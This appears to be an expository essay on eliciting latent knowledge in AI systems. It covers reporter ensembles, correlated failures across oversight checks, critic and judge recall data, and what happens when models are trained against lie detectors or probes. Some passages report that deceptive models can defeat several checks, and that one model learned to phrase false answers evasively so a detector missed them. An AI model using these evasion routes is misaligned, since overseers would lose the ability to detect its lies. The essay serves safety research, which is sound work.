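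They would trust even a single dissenting reporter. They think a reporter that performs well in training but badly on new cases is probably doing something like simulating a person, and a person would say that the diamond is safe. An unexpected report of tampering is therefore more likely to come from a reporter that has detected it. This reasoning fails if developers reward any of the reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with the others.

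The reporters would differ in their regularizers, architectures and training data. Some would train on very carefully labeled data, and others on cases designed to be hard for a bad reporter. Debate and amplification would improve the labels as far as possible. Christiano and colleagues would also withhold some of this data from the predictor, so that it couldn't reliably predict what the human evaluators could detect.

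Nobody knows in advance which regularizer favors a truthful reporter, but with the alarm rule the owner can try many and needs only one to work. A regularizer that favors the human simulator does no harm as long as another reporter raises the alarm.

Using more reporters causes more false alarms when any one of them can reject a plan. If each reporter wrongly rejects 5% of honest plans, and their mistakes are independent, three reporters together reject about 14% of them and twenty reject about 64%.

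Christiano and colleagues think this approach could plausibly work for fairly simple cases, but they expect it to fail for large models that carry out their own learning or optimization. For example, such a predictor might train a smaller model to forecast what the camera will show. The knowledge about the diamond could then be inside the smaller model, and the reporter would have to solve another ELK problem to get it out.

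### Failures that several checks share

Suppose the vault's AI considers 1,000 plans that involve tampering, and the owner has three checks that each miss 10% of them. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss a given plan with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so about one plan gets through. If the checks all miss the same plans, 100 get through.

Real checks are likely to fall between these extremes. If 50 of the 1,000 plans wrongly pass every check and the other misses are independent, three checks let through slightly more than 50 bad plans. Thirty more checks with the same weakness would still let those 50 through. The search procedure makes this worse because it selects for plans that pass.

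A test by Elasky and colleagues gives an idea of how strongly two checks can depend on each other. They measured a judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it judged correctly) separately for cases where the AI critic was right and where it was wrong.

| Critic and judge | Judge's recall when the critic is right | Judge's recall when the critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 90.3% | 56.4% |
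| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 87.5% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 77.5% | 52.2% |

If the critic in the second row were wrong 10% of the time, critic and judge would both be wrong in about 5.3% of cases. If their mistakes were independent and their overall error rates stayed the same, both would be wrong in about 1.7% of cases. Part of the dependence probably comes from the judge accepting bad arguments, and part from questions that are hard for both models.

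The methods relevant to ELK have more specific reasons to fail together. A reporter, a probe and an activation describer may all learn from cases that people judged correctly, and they may all read the same predictor. If that predictor represents people's beliefs more prominently than the truth, all three could learn to report the beliefs. Their agreement would then be much weaker evidence than it appears. Debate and amplification may fail on the same plans as a probe when understanding an attack requires a concept nobody has, because people can't supply the probe's training labels either.

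Mechanistic anomaly detection is more likely to fail in different cases, because it doesn't learn from human answers. The same is true of changing a neuron's value to see whether the predicted footage changes. If researchers can get these methods to work on large predictors, a combination that includes them may be more useful than one with more reporters trained on similar labels.

A model trying to deceive its developers could deliberately defeat several checks. Radhakrishnan proposes testing a safety method on copies of the model that a red team has trained to undermine that method. A comment on Radhakrishnan's post predicts that some scalable oversight techniques will do well on this test, but no weak-to-strong technique will. Radhakrishnan considers the test too harsh for techniques that examine a model's internals, because the red team can shape those internals in ways that a deceptive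 model probably couldn't by itself.

### Training a model against a check

A developer whose lie detector catches a model can discard the model or use the detector's score to train it further. Suppose 50 of 100 models are deceptive and the detector catches 45 of them. If the developer discards those 45, 5 of the remaining 55 models are deceptive, or about 9%. If the developer trains the 45 until they pass, some will become honest and others may learn to avoid detection. If 15 learn to avoid it, 20 of the 100 models are deceptive, including the 5 the detector originally missed. That is fewer than the original 50, but every model now passes, so the detector can't identify the 20.

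*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that both outcomes occur in practice. The detector gave lies told in casual speech, foreign languages and poetry a probability above 0.999 of being lies. After reinforcement learning with the detector in the loop, one model phrased false answers evasively or mixed them with partial truths, and the detector rated these as much less likely to be lies. The researchers conclude that such training is safest with a very accurate detector and a strong penalty for moving away from an honest reference model. Someone trying to solve ELK may have neither, since an honest reference model is close to what they are trying to build.

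The judge's strength also matters when a model trains against it. In their debate experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning step by step and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. With the same debate format, the weakened judge's verdicts became much less reliable during training than the ordinary judge's. Letting the solver reply to the critic helped the weakened judge, but in preliminary tests it had made no difference to the ordinary one. Oversight that works for today's model may therefore need to change as the gap between model and judge grows.

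Training against an internal check could also weaken Radhakrishnan's reason for thinking the red-team test is too harsh. A deceptive model may have little control over its own activations, but gradient descent changes them directly. If the loss includes a probe's score, training can lower that score by making the model honest or by moving the information where the probe doesn't detect it. Developers could keep some probes out of training and use them only to reject models or plans. Those probes should stay informative for longer, but a developer who keeps adjusting the training until the probes give the desired result is still slowly optimizing against them.
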